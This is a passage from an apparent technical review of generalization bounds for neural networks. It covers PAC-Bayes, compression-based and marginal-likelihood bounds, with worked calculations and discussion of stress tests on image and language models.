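As an extreme example, suppose a network has a million weights of size 0.1, but only one affects its predictions, and that weight tolerates noise of 0.01. A round posterior must then use $\sigma=0.01$ for every weight. With the prior of the origin score, each weight adds $0.1^2/(2\cdot 0.01^2)=50$ to the KL divergence, for a total of 50 million. With a prior of width 1 and a separate noise level for each weight, the important weight adds about 4.1, and the others add nothing because their posteriors can match the prior.

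In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained a small network with SGD to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST. Starting from its weights, they used gradient descent to lower the bound itself, adjusting both the centre of the posterior and the noise on each weight. They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and about 470,000 weights, the bound was 16.1%, while the noisy network's test error was 3.4%.

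Their KL divergence was about 5,100 for 55,000 training examples, or 0.09 per example. An origin score of 3.6, the lowest in the label-noise experiment on ResNet-50, corresponds to about 26 per example. The networks and tasks differ, so the comparison is only rough, but it shows how far a vacuous score is from a useful bound. Their bound also depended on the data, and exceeded 100% when they trained the same architecture on random labels.

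The large comparisons used isotropic posteriors, even though optimized ones do much better. Jiang and colleagues considered optimizing the posterior and expected it might strengthen the correlations, but doing so for that many networks would have taken too much compute.

Later researchers tightened the certificates mainly by improving the prior. They train a first network on part of the data, centre the prior on its weights, and evaluate the bound only on the remaining examples. This is valid because the prior does not depend on those examples. With 50,000 images split in half and a KL divergence of 100, the square-root term is 4.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. Training networks to minimise the bound directly has also produced accurate networks with tight certificates.

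By 2026, the theory also provided non-vacuous certificates for noisy convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with adversarially perturbed inputs. Other work considers the whole region of weight space that training visits, instead of a distribution around one solution, and measures the region's complexity with geometric quantities such as fractal dimension. It is unclear how much of the bounds' remaining looseness comes from the usual restriction to independent Gaussian noise on each weight.

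A tight bound is not necessarily a good explanation of generalization, and Zhang and Louis relay the concern that optimization makes bounds numerically tighter but less insightful. The data-dependent prior is the clearest case. If the second half of the data does not move the weights, the KL divergence is zero and the square-root term falls to 1.6 points. But the second half is then an ordinary test set, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives an even smaller margin of 0.8 points. The bound is tight because the first half of the data already produced a good network, and it does not explain why that happened.

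The certificate also applies to the noisy, optimized network, not the one SGD produced. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, the original network had a test error of 1.8%, about half that of its noisy version. Optimizing the posterior may remove much of the dependence on the optimizer and the length of training, since they determine only where the search begins. This is an open question, because Zhang and Louis ran their stress tests on the scores that take little compute and not on these Gaussian certificates. They also tested another kind of optimized PAC-Bayes bound, whose prior favours networks with short descriptions.

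## Compression-based bounds

If the prior favours networks with short descriptions, the PAC-Bayes bound depends on the size of the file needed to store the network. A network that fits the training data and can be stored in a small file has little room for memorized examples. Zhang and Louis call the best-known bound of this kind the tightest in existence, and they separately examined why it is so tight.

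### From file size to a bound

The simplest compression-based bound needs only Hoeffding's inequality and a code, which is a rule that gives each network its own string of bits. The code must not depend on the training data, and no string may be the beginning of another. This limits how many networks can have short strings. A one-bit string rules out the half of all longer strings that begin with it, and a two-bit string rules out a quarter. In general, a string of $b$ bits rules out a share of $2^{-b}$, and the shares for all the networks add up to at most 1.

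For one network fixed in advance, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Now allow each network a failure probability of $\delta$ times its share. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}=\delta\,2^{-b}$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

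The failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the inequality holds for every network at once, including the one that training returns.

For a network described in 10,000 bits, with 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, $b\ln 2$ is 6,931 and $\ln 20$ is about 3. Dividing their sum by 100,000 gives 0.069, and the square root is 0.263. If the network gets 5% of the training images wrong, its true error is below about 31.3%. The confidence level affects this bound much less than the description length does, and raising it to 99.9% changes the result by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

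The penalty reaches 100 percentage points at about 2.9 bits per training example, or 144,000 bits for 50,000 images. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1.65 million weights, which take up 53 million bits at the usual 32 bits per weight. The penalty is then about 1,900 points, so the network would have to be compressed more than 360-fold before the bound could fall below 100% error.

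A network that fits random labels cannot be compressed that far. A random label from ten classes takes about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them take about 166,000 bits, and almost no random sequence has a much shorter description. A network that reproduces the labels from the images is a description of them, so it needs about as many bits, which is above the limit of 144,000. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2022) gives the general form of this argument. Description length distinguishes random labels from true ones by construction, unlike measures based on the architecture alone.

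### Training networks that compress well

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues brought compression into the study of deep networks in 2018. Their method relied on trained networks tolerating small disturbances, and used random projections to rebuild weight matrices from fewer numbers. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), by Wenda Zhou and colleagues, gave the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of practical size. Their error bound for ImageNet was 96.5%, which they described as far from tight. They estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would get a sharp bound if it fitted into 30 KB, about a tenth of the size they had achieved. With 1.2 million images, the simple formula puts that bound at about 37%, against a test error of 30%.

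Lotfi and colleagues train networks to be compressible from the start. They write the $D$ weights of a network as

$$\theta=\theta_0+Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the random starting weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $w$ is a list of only $d$ numbers. Training changes only $w$, so it searches a random $d$-dimensional slice of the space of all weights. A random seed generates $\theta_0$ and $P$, so neither adds to the description.

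They then quantize $w$, rounding each of its numbers to one of a few allowed levels. They adjust the levels and the numbers together over another 30 epochs so that the network can adapt to the rounding. Finally, they store the result with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common levels than for rare ones. For CIFAR-10, the best choice was 3,500 numbers and seven levels. If all the levels are equally common, the numbers take $3{,}500\times\log_2 7\approx 9{,}800$ bits. A table of the levels and their frequencies adds about 200, which brings the total close to the 10,000 bits of the worked example.

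Lotfi and colleagues choose the best dimension after seeing the data, but the code must be fixed beforehand, so they include the choice in the description. Their full grid combines 18 dimensions, four learning rates, five settings for the levels and two ways of initializing the levels, and specifying one of these 720 combinations takes less than ten bits. They put the total description length into a PAC-Bayes inequality that is sharper than the square-root formula, especially when the error is small.

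| Dataset | Subspace dimension | Compressed size | Bound on the error | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 21.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,500 | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,500 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 10,000 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 100% |
| ImageNet | – | 46 KB | 93.5% | 96.5% |

Using part of the data to set the prior lowers the CIFAR-10 bound to 16.6%. But the search then always selects a dimension of zero, so these bounds, too, are little more than a score on held-out data. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that only priors independent of the data can explain learning.

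"PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization" bases its claim partly on experiments that destroy structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compressed better than a fully connected one with the same 500,000 weights, and its error bound was lower. When the pixels were shuffled, the convolutional network became the less compressible of the two. When the labels were shuffled, the error bound was 100% for both networks at every subspace dimension. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 error bound from 58.2% to 35.1%, because the pretrained weights need fewer changes. In each case, compressibility changed in the direction one would expect generalization to change.

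### Error or complexity?

Zhang and Louis recomputed the bound on growing samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and plotted its parts separately. The compressed network's training error was large and rose with training set size until it tracked its test error. The KL divergence, which is the description length in different units, stayed almost flat on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 run used a dimension of 3,500, and a second run with 10,000 showed the same pattern.

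They conclude that the bound is tight mainly because its training-error term is already close to the test error, and that the complexity term contributes little. An ordinary deep network has almost no training error, so in their view a bound that needs a large training error measures the quality of the compression scheme and does not explain why the original network generalizes. They also read the flat KL divergence as a sign that the complexity term is insensitive to the amount and difficulty of the data.

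The numbers published by Lotfi and colleagues partly support this, since the error term dominates on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. The bounds and sizes in the table imply that the compressed network gets roughly 32% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong, so training error makes up more than half of the 58.2% bound. The same calculation gives a training error of about 4% on MNIST, where the complexity penalty accounts for nearly two thirds of the 11.6% bound.

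The argument from the flat KL divergence is weaker. The bound divides the KL divergence by $n$, so the penalty falls as $n$ grows even if the KL divergence stays flat. A 10,000-bit description adds 83 percentage points to the bound with 5,000 examples, 26 with 50,000 and 8 with 500,000. The rise in training error is also expected of a small model, which can fit a few hundred images closely but not 50,000.

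Fixing the dimension also largely determines the KL divergence in advance. Encoding 3,500 numbers with seven possible levels takes at most about 9,800 bits however many examples there are, and takes far fewer only if some levels are much more common than others. With a dimension of 10,000, the maximum is about 28,000 bits. Lotfi and colleagues instead search for the best dimension on each dataset, and the table shows that harder datasets generally got larger dimensions and longer descriptions. The flat curves therefore come at least partly from how Zhang and Louis set up the audit.

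Lotfi and colleagues did not vary the number of examples within a dataset, so their results do not include the learning curve that would settle the question. Under the formula, a budget of 28,000 bits adds 44 percentage points to the bound with 50,000 examples and 140 with 5,000. This suggests that a search would choose a small dimension for a small sample and a larger one as the data grew, so the KL divergence would rise with $n$, but more slowly than $n$.

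*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) found this kind of shift in compression bounds for language models fine-tuned to judge whether another model's output is safe. On the two small datasets, with 792 and 1,344 examples, storing each number in 2 bits gave the lowest bounds on average. On the two large ones, with about 29,000 and 300,000 examples, 4 bits were better, because the extra length added little to the bound and coarser rounding raised the training error. On the large datasets, the bound depended more on the training error than on the complexity penalty, as Zhang and Louis observed. But a good bound should behave this way, because with plenty of data a simple model's training error is close to its true error.

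The remaining part of the objection is that the theorem covers only the compressed network. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether one can relate the original network's error to the compressed network's error.

### Is simplicity plus fit the explanation?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, instead treats the error term as half of the explanation for generalization rather than a distraction from it. Wilson, who also co-authored the study by Lotfi and colleagues, argues that a model generalizes when it fits the data and has a short description, and that the description-length bound formalizes this. Anyone can compute the bound by training a model and measuring its training error and the size of its stored file.

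Wilson's main example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each coefficient. If the data lie near a simple curve, the fit uses mostly low orders. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial can still pass through every point. This ability to fit noise does no harm, because the penalty favors simple solutions whenever the data permit them. Wilson calls a preference like this a soft inductive bias and argues that large neural networks have one too. In another experiment, a polynomial of order 15 with this penalty did as well as or better than both an unpenalized polynomial of order 15 and a polynomial of order 2. This was true at every sample size, for both simple and complicated target functions.

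Whether this answers Zhang and Louis depends on which network needs explaining. Wilson's argument applies directly to a network with both low training error and a short description. The MNIST network comes close, with about 4% training error in 0.4 KB. For CIFAR-10, a 1.2 KB description explains why a network that gets two thirds of the images right does about as well on new ones, but it doesn't explain the higher accuracy of an ordinary network. Better codes might close the gap, and Lotfi and colleagues doubt that their compression is near the limit. They also don't claim that a network must be compressible to generalize, so failing to compress one doesn't show that it will generalize poorly. Wilson's explanation also assumes that real data have simple structure, since no bound of this type can be tight for every algorithm and dataset.

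Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, try to bound the error of a trained network without compressing it. Their method divides the input space into regions and adds to the training error a term based on how many training examples fall into each region. They report non-vacuous bounds for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million weights, including a bound of 30% for a vision transformer with a validation error of 20%. But in the version they compute, the added term does not depend on what the network has learned. With the same images and regions, it would be just as small for the Inception network that reached 95% training accuracy on random ImageNet labels. That network's true error must be close to 100%, which is a strong reason to doubt that the theorem holds, as stated, for every network trained on the sample.

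### Language models

Language models offer compression bounds much more data. A model makes a prediction for every token (a word or a piece of one), so recent bounds count tokens instead of documents. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use a bound of this type, in which the average loss on new text exceeds the training loss by at most about

$$C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,\qquad C\approx\frac{L\ln 2}{D}.$$

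Here $L$ is the length of the model's description in bits, $D$ the number of training tokens, $V$ the size of the vocabulary, and $\Sigma$ a term for how much the loss varies.

The previous best bounds for large language models used quantization to 4 bits per weight. Models are commonly trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which gives $C\approx 0.14$ at every scale. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the penalty is at least 2.0, compared with a loss of 10.8 for uniform guessing. A code with a fixed number of bits per weight therefore cannot be used to show that the gap shrinks as models grow.

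Qiu and colleagues encode the training run instead of the weights. A student model generates candidate training texts using reproducible random numbers. The procedure uses a teacher model, which trains on real data, to accept one candidate so that the accepted text is a random draw from the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that text, and the process repeats. The code records only which candidates the procedure accepted, and this is enough to rerun the student's training exactly, without the teacher.

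Encoding each choice of word takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student. Suppose the student gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each, and the teacher gives them 75% and 25%. Recording the actual word with the student's probabilities would take 1 bit, but the KL divergence is only 0.19 bits. It is zero if the two models agree. The code length therefore depends on how much the student learns, not on how many weights it has or how unpredictable the text is.

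With 2 billion training tokens, the bound and the test loss both fell as the models grew. This held on web text and on CIFAR-5M, a set of synthetic images that the models processed pixel by pixel. With 20 tokens per weight, the bound was tighter than the one from an idealized 4-bit code, which Qiu and colleagues assumed to lose no accuracy. The number of bits per weight fell as a power of the model size, so if the trend continues, the guaranteed gap will shrink to zero. For a fixed test loss, the total description got shorter as the number of weights rose a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues prove that a code of the calculated length exists, but finding the right candidates to construct it would take impossibly long. The bound also applies to the student, not to the teacher that trained on real data.

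Fine-tuning makes compression easier, since the description needs to cover only the change to an existing model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers and training rewards those that pass an automatic check, such as unit tests for a program. A generalization bound for this setting must account for randomness in both the choice of questions and the sampling of answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rewrote the sampling so that all its randomness comes from noise that does not depend on the model. Once the noise is fixed, the model's answer to each question is fixed too, and the usual compression argument applies.

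They first trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion weights, with ordinary fine-tuning. Then they trained a second copy to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, which they quantized to five levels. The copy kept 84–97% of the first version's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, its guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the copy's measured accuracy. In the first three areas, which had about 450,000 questions each, the complexity penalty was 7 to 8 points. By their formula, this corresponds to only about 5,000 to 7,000 bits.

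Lamb and colleagues used only 80 bits for one judge model with 8 billion weights. With 792 examples, those 80 bits add about 19 percentage points to the bound under the simple formula. Such results don't explain why the original model generalizes, because the bound takes that model as given. The bound also holds only if the original model did not learn from the examples used to compute it, which is hard to verify when public test questions may be in its training data.

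### Compression bounds under the four stress tests

| Bound | Harder data | More data | Training recipe | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | Yes | Only in the audit by Zhang and Louis, at fixed dimensions | Yes | No |
| Qiu and colleagues | Partly | Only together with model size | Model size, but not the optimizer | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Four subject areas | Not separately | Compression method only | No |
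| Lamb and colleagues | Four datasets | Only across datasets | Fine-tuning method | No |

The subspace bounds are robust to changes of optimizer. Lotfi and colleagues compared ordinary small-batch training with full-batch training, which uses the whole dataset at every step, at several strengths of weight decay. On MNIST, the bound was 11.6% with small batches and 11.2% to 12.5% with full batches. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it was 58.2% with small batches and 61.4% to 65.8% with full batches. The path norm, by contrast, changed by orders of magnitude when Zhang and Louis switched optimizers. This comparison slightly favors the bounds, because the optimizer's only role is to train the compressed network, and the theorem applies to any network that results.

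Changes in model size cause more trouble. When Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of the convolutional network, the best bound came from a network with slightly more weights than training images. Wider networks had worse bounds, although they usually generalize better. The requential code corrects this for language models, but the bounds for the judges studied by Lamb and colleagues have the same problem as those for the image classifiers. On their largest dataset, the standard fine-tuning method had a bound of 100%, and their most compact method had bounds between 16.9% and 22.6%. Yet the compact method made 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points more errors on test data, so choosing between the two by their bounds would have meant picking the less accurate judge.

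Only Qiu and colleagues tested longer training. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the complexity penalty rose faster than the training loss fell, so the bound was best after about one pass. They interpret this as a prediction of gradual overfitting. But the requential code adds bits at every step and never removes any, even if the model later loses what it learned from them. The penalty would therefore still rise in a run like the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues, where test error keeps falling slowly long after interpolation.

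## Measuring functions instead of weights

Many settings of the weights compute the same function, but most of the measures discussed so far depend on which setting training reaches. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the probability that an untrained network with random weights fits the training set, which does not depend on the trained weights.

### Fitting the data by chance

In a two-class problem, a network whose weights are drawn at random from its initialization distribution usually misclassifies about half of the training images. Very rarely, a draw classifies every training image correctly. The probability of such a draw is the marginal likelihood of the training set, $P$. It depends on the architecture, the initialization distribution and the data, and calculating it involves no training.

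$P$ is informative about generalization because functions with high error seldom fit many examples. A function with a true error of 10% classifies 10,000 random examples correctly with probability $0.9^{10{,}000}$, or about $e^{-1054}$. Even if $P$ is only $e^{-1000}$, about 1 in $10^{434}$, functions with errors of 10% or more contribute at most $e^{-1054}$ to it on average, so nearly all the functions that fit must have errors below 10%.

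Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, turned this idea into a bound, which Zhang and Louis call ML-PACBayes:

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon)\;<\;\frac{\ln\frac1P+\ln n+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln\frac1\gamma}{n-1}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the true error of a function drawn at random from those that fit all $n$ training examples. Each function's chance of being drawn is proportional to the probability that random weights produce it. For all but a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, the bound holds for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of the draws.

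With $\ln(1/P)=1{,}000$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=\gamma=0.01$, the other three terms add up to 18.4. Dividing 1,018.4 by 9,999 gives 0.102, so the error is at most $1-e^{-0.102}$, or about 9.7%. Because of the logarithm on the left, the bound never exceeds 100%.

The proof follows the same steps as the example. Fix an error level $\varepsilon_0$. Averaged over training sets, the functions with at least this error that still fit the data have a total probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon_0)^n$. A positive quantity is rarely many times larger than its average, so for all but a share $\delta$ of training sets this total is at most $(1-\varepsilon_0)^n/\delta$. Dividing by $P$ bounds the share of bad functions among those that fit. Setting this bound to $\gamma$ and solving for $\varepsilon_0$ gives the bound without the $\ln n$ and with $n$ instead of $n-1$. The $\ln n$ and the $n-1$ come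 from choosing $\varepsilon_0$ after seeing the data, which is necessary because $P$ is not known before.

For random labels, $\ln(1/P)$ is typically at least about 6,931, because there are $2^{10{,}000}$ ways to sort 10,000 images into two classes and $P$ averages $2^{-10{,}000}$ over them. The bound is then about 50%, the error of guessing.

Measuring functions also avoids a penalty in weight-based PAC-Bayes bounds. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of 1,024 units has 1,024! orderings, and a prior centred on zero gives them all the same density. A posterior concentrated on one ordering therefore has a KL divergence from the prior of at least $\ln(1024!)$, or about 6,080. With 10,000 examples, this alone adds 55 percentage points to the square-root form of the bound. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove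 that the divergence between two distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights that produce them.

### Estimating the probability

A probability of 1 in $10^{434}$ is too small to estimate by drawing networks and counting successes, so Valle-Pérez and Louis use an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. When the weights are random, a wide network's output is a sum of many small random contributions from its last hidden layer, so it follows a normal distribution. The outputs for several images follow a joint normal distribution, and a random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. The kernel, a table of covariances between the outputs for every pair of images, determines the process.

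The network's answer is the sign of its output, so $P$ is the probability that $n$ correlated normal variables all have the right signs. If the outputs for two images have a correlation of 0.9, both are positive with probability 0.43, while the first is positive and the second negative with probability only 0.07. $P$ is therefore higher when similar images have the same label, so wrong labels, which give many similar images different labels, should lower it.

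For most architectures the kernel has no convenient formula, so Valle-Pérez and Louis estimate it. They draw one random network for every ten training examples, record the activity of the last hidden layer for each image, and average the products for every pair of images. They then use a second approximation, expectation propagation, to estimate the probability that all the signs are right. The computation for this step grows with the cube of $n$, which limits it in practice to about 100,000 examples.

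### Harder data, more data and other architectures

Valle-Pérez and Louis ran more than 1,000 experiments on 19 architectures and five image datasets reduced to two classes. They trained the networks to zero training error, mostly with Adam, and compared their test errors with the bound. With 10,000 training examples, the bound rose with the share of wrong labels for both a convolutional and a fully connected network, and it ranked the datasets correctly by test error. Wilson reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where the marginal likelihood fell as the share of altered labels grew, for both a Gaussian process and a ResNet.

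The bound also followed the learning curves, and there is a mathematical reason for this. The marginal likelihood is a product with one factor for each training example, namely the probability of its label given all the earlier examples. Each factor is 1 minus the chance of a mistake at that point, so $\ln(1/P)$ is roughly the sum of the errors along the learning curve. If the error falls as $b\,n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the sum grows as $b\,n^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$. Dividing by $n$ gives

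$$\text{bound}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\;b\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The bound falls at the same rate as the error and is larger by a constant factor, which is 2 for $\alpha=0.5$. The factor can be larger if the mistakes are concentrated on a few difficult inputs. No valid bound on the expected error can average less than that error, so Valle-Pérez and Louis call theirs optimal up to a constant for large training sets. The claim covers only learning curves that follow a power law and functions drawn at random as described above. Gastpar and colleagues ask for this kind of stated range.

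The measured exponents clustered by dataset, and the exponents of the bound correlated well with them. The exact values differed, probably because expectation propagation introduces a systematic error. For the fully connected network, the bound matched a sudden drop in error between 4,000 and 15,000 examples on a set of handwritten characters, but such close agreement was rare for other architectures. The bound also mostly ranked the architectures correctly, especially for large training sets. For example, it gave the right order for networks with average pooling, max pooling or no pooling, where pooling means summarizing neighbouring signals.

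Zhang and Louis then ran the bound through some of the tests that the weight-based measures had failed. For ResNet-50, it ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly and reproduced their different slopes, whereas the origin score had been nearly the same for all three. It also rose smoothly as they corrupted the labels of 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images.

### Shuffled pixels

A good measure should change when the information in the images is destroyed, but not when the data changes in a way that leaves the task as hard as before. The MNIST test with independent random pixel orders, where the origin score fell for ResNet-50, checks the first requirement. To check the second, Zhang and Louis rearranged the pixels of every image, in both the training and test sets, in the same random order. In the test with independent orders, each training image must have had its own order, because the bound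 depends only on the training set, and one order shared by all the training images would not have changed the bound for the fully connected network.

Each range in the table covers both rules for choosing which version of the network to keep, best loss or best accuracy. The test error ranges also cover both optimizers.

| Network and images | Test error | ML-PACBayes | Path norm, SGD | Path norm, Adam |
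|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, intact | 3.1–3.4% | 14.2% | 0.080–0.081 | 0.17–0.38 |
| Fully connected, shared order | 3.2–3.4% | 14.2% | 0.080–0.081 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Fully connected, independent orders | 48.8–49.8% | 53.2% | 0.105–0.124 | 5.7–6.6 |
| ResNet-50, intact | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% | 2,973–2,980 | 0.02–0.17 |
| ResNet-50, shared order | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% | 3,002–3,375 | 0.016–0.021 |
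| ResNet-50, independent orders | 43.7–46.0% | 50.4% | 67–117 | 0.081–0.084 |

A fully connected network treats all pixels alike, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same order makes no difference to it. Its bound stayed at 14.2% because reordering the pixels does not change the distribution of functions that random weights produce. ResNet-50 relies on neighbouring pixels, and the same shuffling more than doubled its test error and raised its bound from 10.1% to 17.0%. When each image's pixels were shuffled in a different order, the bounds for both networks rose to about the level for random labels.

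The bound ranked the two architectures correctly in each version. ResNet-50 had the lower test error and the lower bound on intact images, and the fully connected network had the lower values of both with a shared order. However, the bound is loose, at four to seven times the test error on intact images.

The path norm was usable only within some training recipes. For the fully connected network, it was stable with SGD when every image's pixels were shuffled in the same order, and it rose when the signal was destroyed. But it rose by at most 55% with SGD and more than 17-fold with Adam, and some of Adam's values for intact images were higher than SGD's for images without signal. For ResNet-50 trained with SGD, destroying the signal lowered the path norm by a factor of 25 or more. The origin score fell in all four ResNet-50 runs when every image's pixels were shuffled in the same order, although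 the test error more than doubled.

### A score fixed before training

The architecture, starting distribution and training set determine the ML-PACBayes bound, so it is not a post-training measure, which complicates any comparison with norms or sharpness. The bound stays the same if someone swaps SGD for Adam, raises the learning rate a hundredfold or trains for another million steps. It therefore passes every test of stability under a new recipe, but so does the number of weights, which had zero spread at equal test error. The bound's results on harder data and larger training sets are real evidence, because those changes do affect $P$ and could have moved the bound the wrong way.

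Zhang and Louis regard the insensitivity as a virtue in a predictor but acknowledge that it is also a limitation. The limitation is plainest in grokking, where the bound has the same value before and after the network begins to generalize, even if the test error drops from near chance to near zero. This result does not contradict the theorem, which allows exceptions for a share $\gamma$ of the functions that fit the training data, and the memorizing network may be one of them. But because the bound cannot distinguish the memorizing network from the generalizing one, it cannot track the change in test error.

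The theorem also does not strictly cover networks trained with SGD or Adam, only functions drawn at random from those that fit the data. Valle-Pérez and Louis rely on an experimental study they co-wrote with Chris Mingard, which found that SGD reaches functions with probabilities close to those of such a draw. They separate the question of why large networks generalize at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalizes well, for instance by tuning the batch size, and they intend the bound mainly for the first. That division is reasonable, but most users of post-training measures want help with tuning, and a constant is useless for that.

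The learning-curve comparison with the origin score is also flawed because the measures were tested on different tasks. For technical reasons, Zhang and Louis used two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for ML-PACBayes, but kept all ten classes for the other measures. This weakens the contrast between the plots, but not the finding that the bound followed the errors on its own task. Their label-noise experiment is a fairer comparison, since all the measures in it used two classes. The theorem itself is about two classes, and Zhang and Louis expect standard techniques to extend it to more.

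### Networks that learn new features

A Gaussian process treats the network's last hidden layer as a fixed set of random features. But real networks change their internal representations during training, which researchers call feature learning, and this makes a very large difference on some tasks.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared trained networks with their neural tangent kernel, a model of how a network would learn if its features did not change during training. On staircase functions, artificial problems in which simple parts of the answer help to find more complex ones, the two performed alike up to about 1,000 examples. Beyond that, the networks' error was orders of magnitude lower. On CIFAR-10, a gap appeared only at about 10,000 examples.

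This kernel is not the one in the Gaussian process behind ML-PACBayes, but both describe networks whose features do not adapt to the data. If the bound's estimate behaves similarly, it should stay high on staircase functions while the trained network's test error falls sharply. The results on image data may therefore be partly due to datasets and sizes where feature learning matters little. Heavy data augmentation, fine-tuning and narrow layers also take networks further from the Gaussian process. These weaknesses lie in the estimate, because the theorem holds for any prior. Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest that a finite-width calculation might capture effects the present one omits.

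Measuring the strength of feature learning directly on the trained network is fragile in much the same way as measuring a norm. Göring and colleagues tested several definitions of this strength, such as how far the tangent kernel moves during training. On CIFAR-10, the kernel moved about as far with true labels as with shuffled ones. On the staircase functions, the distance differed between true and shuffled labels from about 3,000 examples onwards. But when they multiplied the network's output by 100, this difference vanished while the error barely changed.

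Zhang and Louis reply that they use ML-PACBayes as a calibration tool, not as an authority. They recommend rerunning the same tests in settings that the Gaussian process describes poorly. If the bound stopped tracking the error there but some post-training measure still tracked it, they would count that in favour of the post-training measure.

### When the marginal likelihood misleads

Another objection concerns $P$ itself, however accurately one computes it. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, point out that the probability of generating the training data from a prior is not the same as the ability to predict new data after learning from them. (Lotfi also led the work on compression bounds.)

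The two can differ because $P$ is a product, so the low probabilities from a model's early mistakes remain factors in it even if the model then learns fast. Suppose architecture A gives each new label a probability of 90% from the first example on, while architecture B gives each of the first 1,000 labels 50% and every later label 99%.

| | A, 5,000 examples | B, 5,000 examples | A, 50,000 examples | B, 50,000 examples |
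|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln(1/P)$ | 527 | 733 | 5,268 | 1,186 |
| ML-PACBayes bound | 10.3% | 14% | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Error on new data | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

Both bounds are valid at 5,000 examples, but they rank the architecture with ten times the error as better. The ranking becomes correct only after about 7,200 examples. This may partly explain why Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound ranked datasets and architectures more reliably on larger training sets.

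Lotfi and colleagues found in experiments that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with generalization across neural architectures. Using it to choose settings can cause both underfitting and overfitting. They also argue that its formal link to PAC-Bayes bounds does not justify using it to select models. Many of these applications replace the true marginal likelihood with a rough approximation around the trained weights, which they consider unsuitable for choosing modern architectures. Their results therefore do not directly show that ML-PACBayes fails.

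They do defend the marginal likelihood for comparing fixed hypotheses. General relativity, for example, allows few orbits for Mercury other than the one astronomers observe, so it gives that orbit a higher probability than a more flexible theory would.

The result also depends on the prior. Wilson discusses a textbook example in which the marginal likelihood is higher for a polynomial of intermediate order than for a high-order one, because the prior allows coefficients of the same typical size at every order. A prior with smaller high-order coefficients can reverse the result. For neural networks, the corresponding choices are the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights.

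Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first part of the product and so measures how well the model predicts later examples given the earlier ones. Leaving out the first 1,000 examples in the table would favour B at both sizes. They found this version better aligned with generalization and useful for tuning. However, like the PAC-Bayes bounds with data-dependent priors, it is close to a score on held-out data.

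### The volume around a trained network

Function-based measures can also start from the finished network. In sharpness experiments by Zhang, Reid and colleagues, the prior probability of the function that training found still predicted test error when flatness no longer did. This probability is hard to estimate for large networks because the same function occurs in many separate places in weight space.

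Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure only the region around the trained weights. They define the local volume as the probability that randomly drawn starting weights land in this region. A point belongs to the region if every network on the straight line from the trained weights to that point behaves almost like the trained one. In the version they focus on, this means that the KL divergence between the two networks' output probabilities stays below a small threshold on a set of inputs, which don't need labels.

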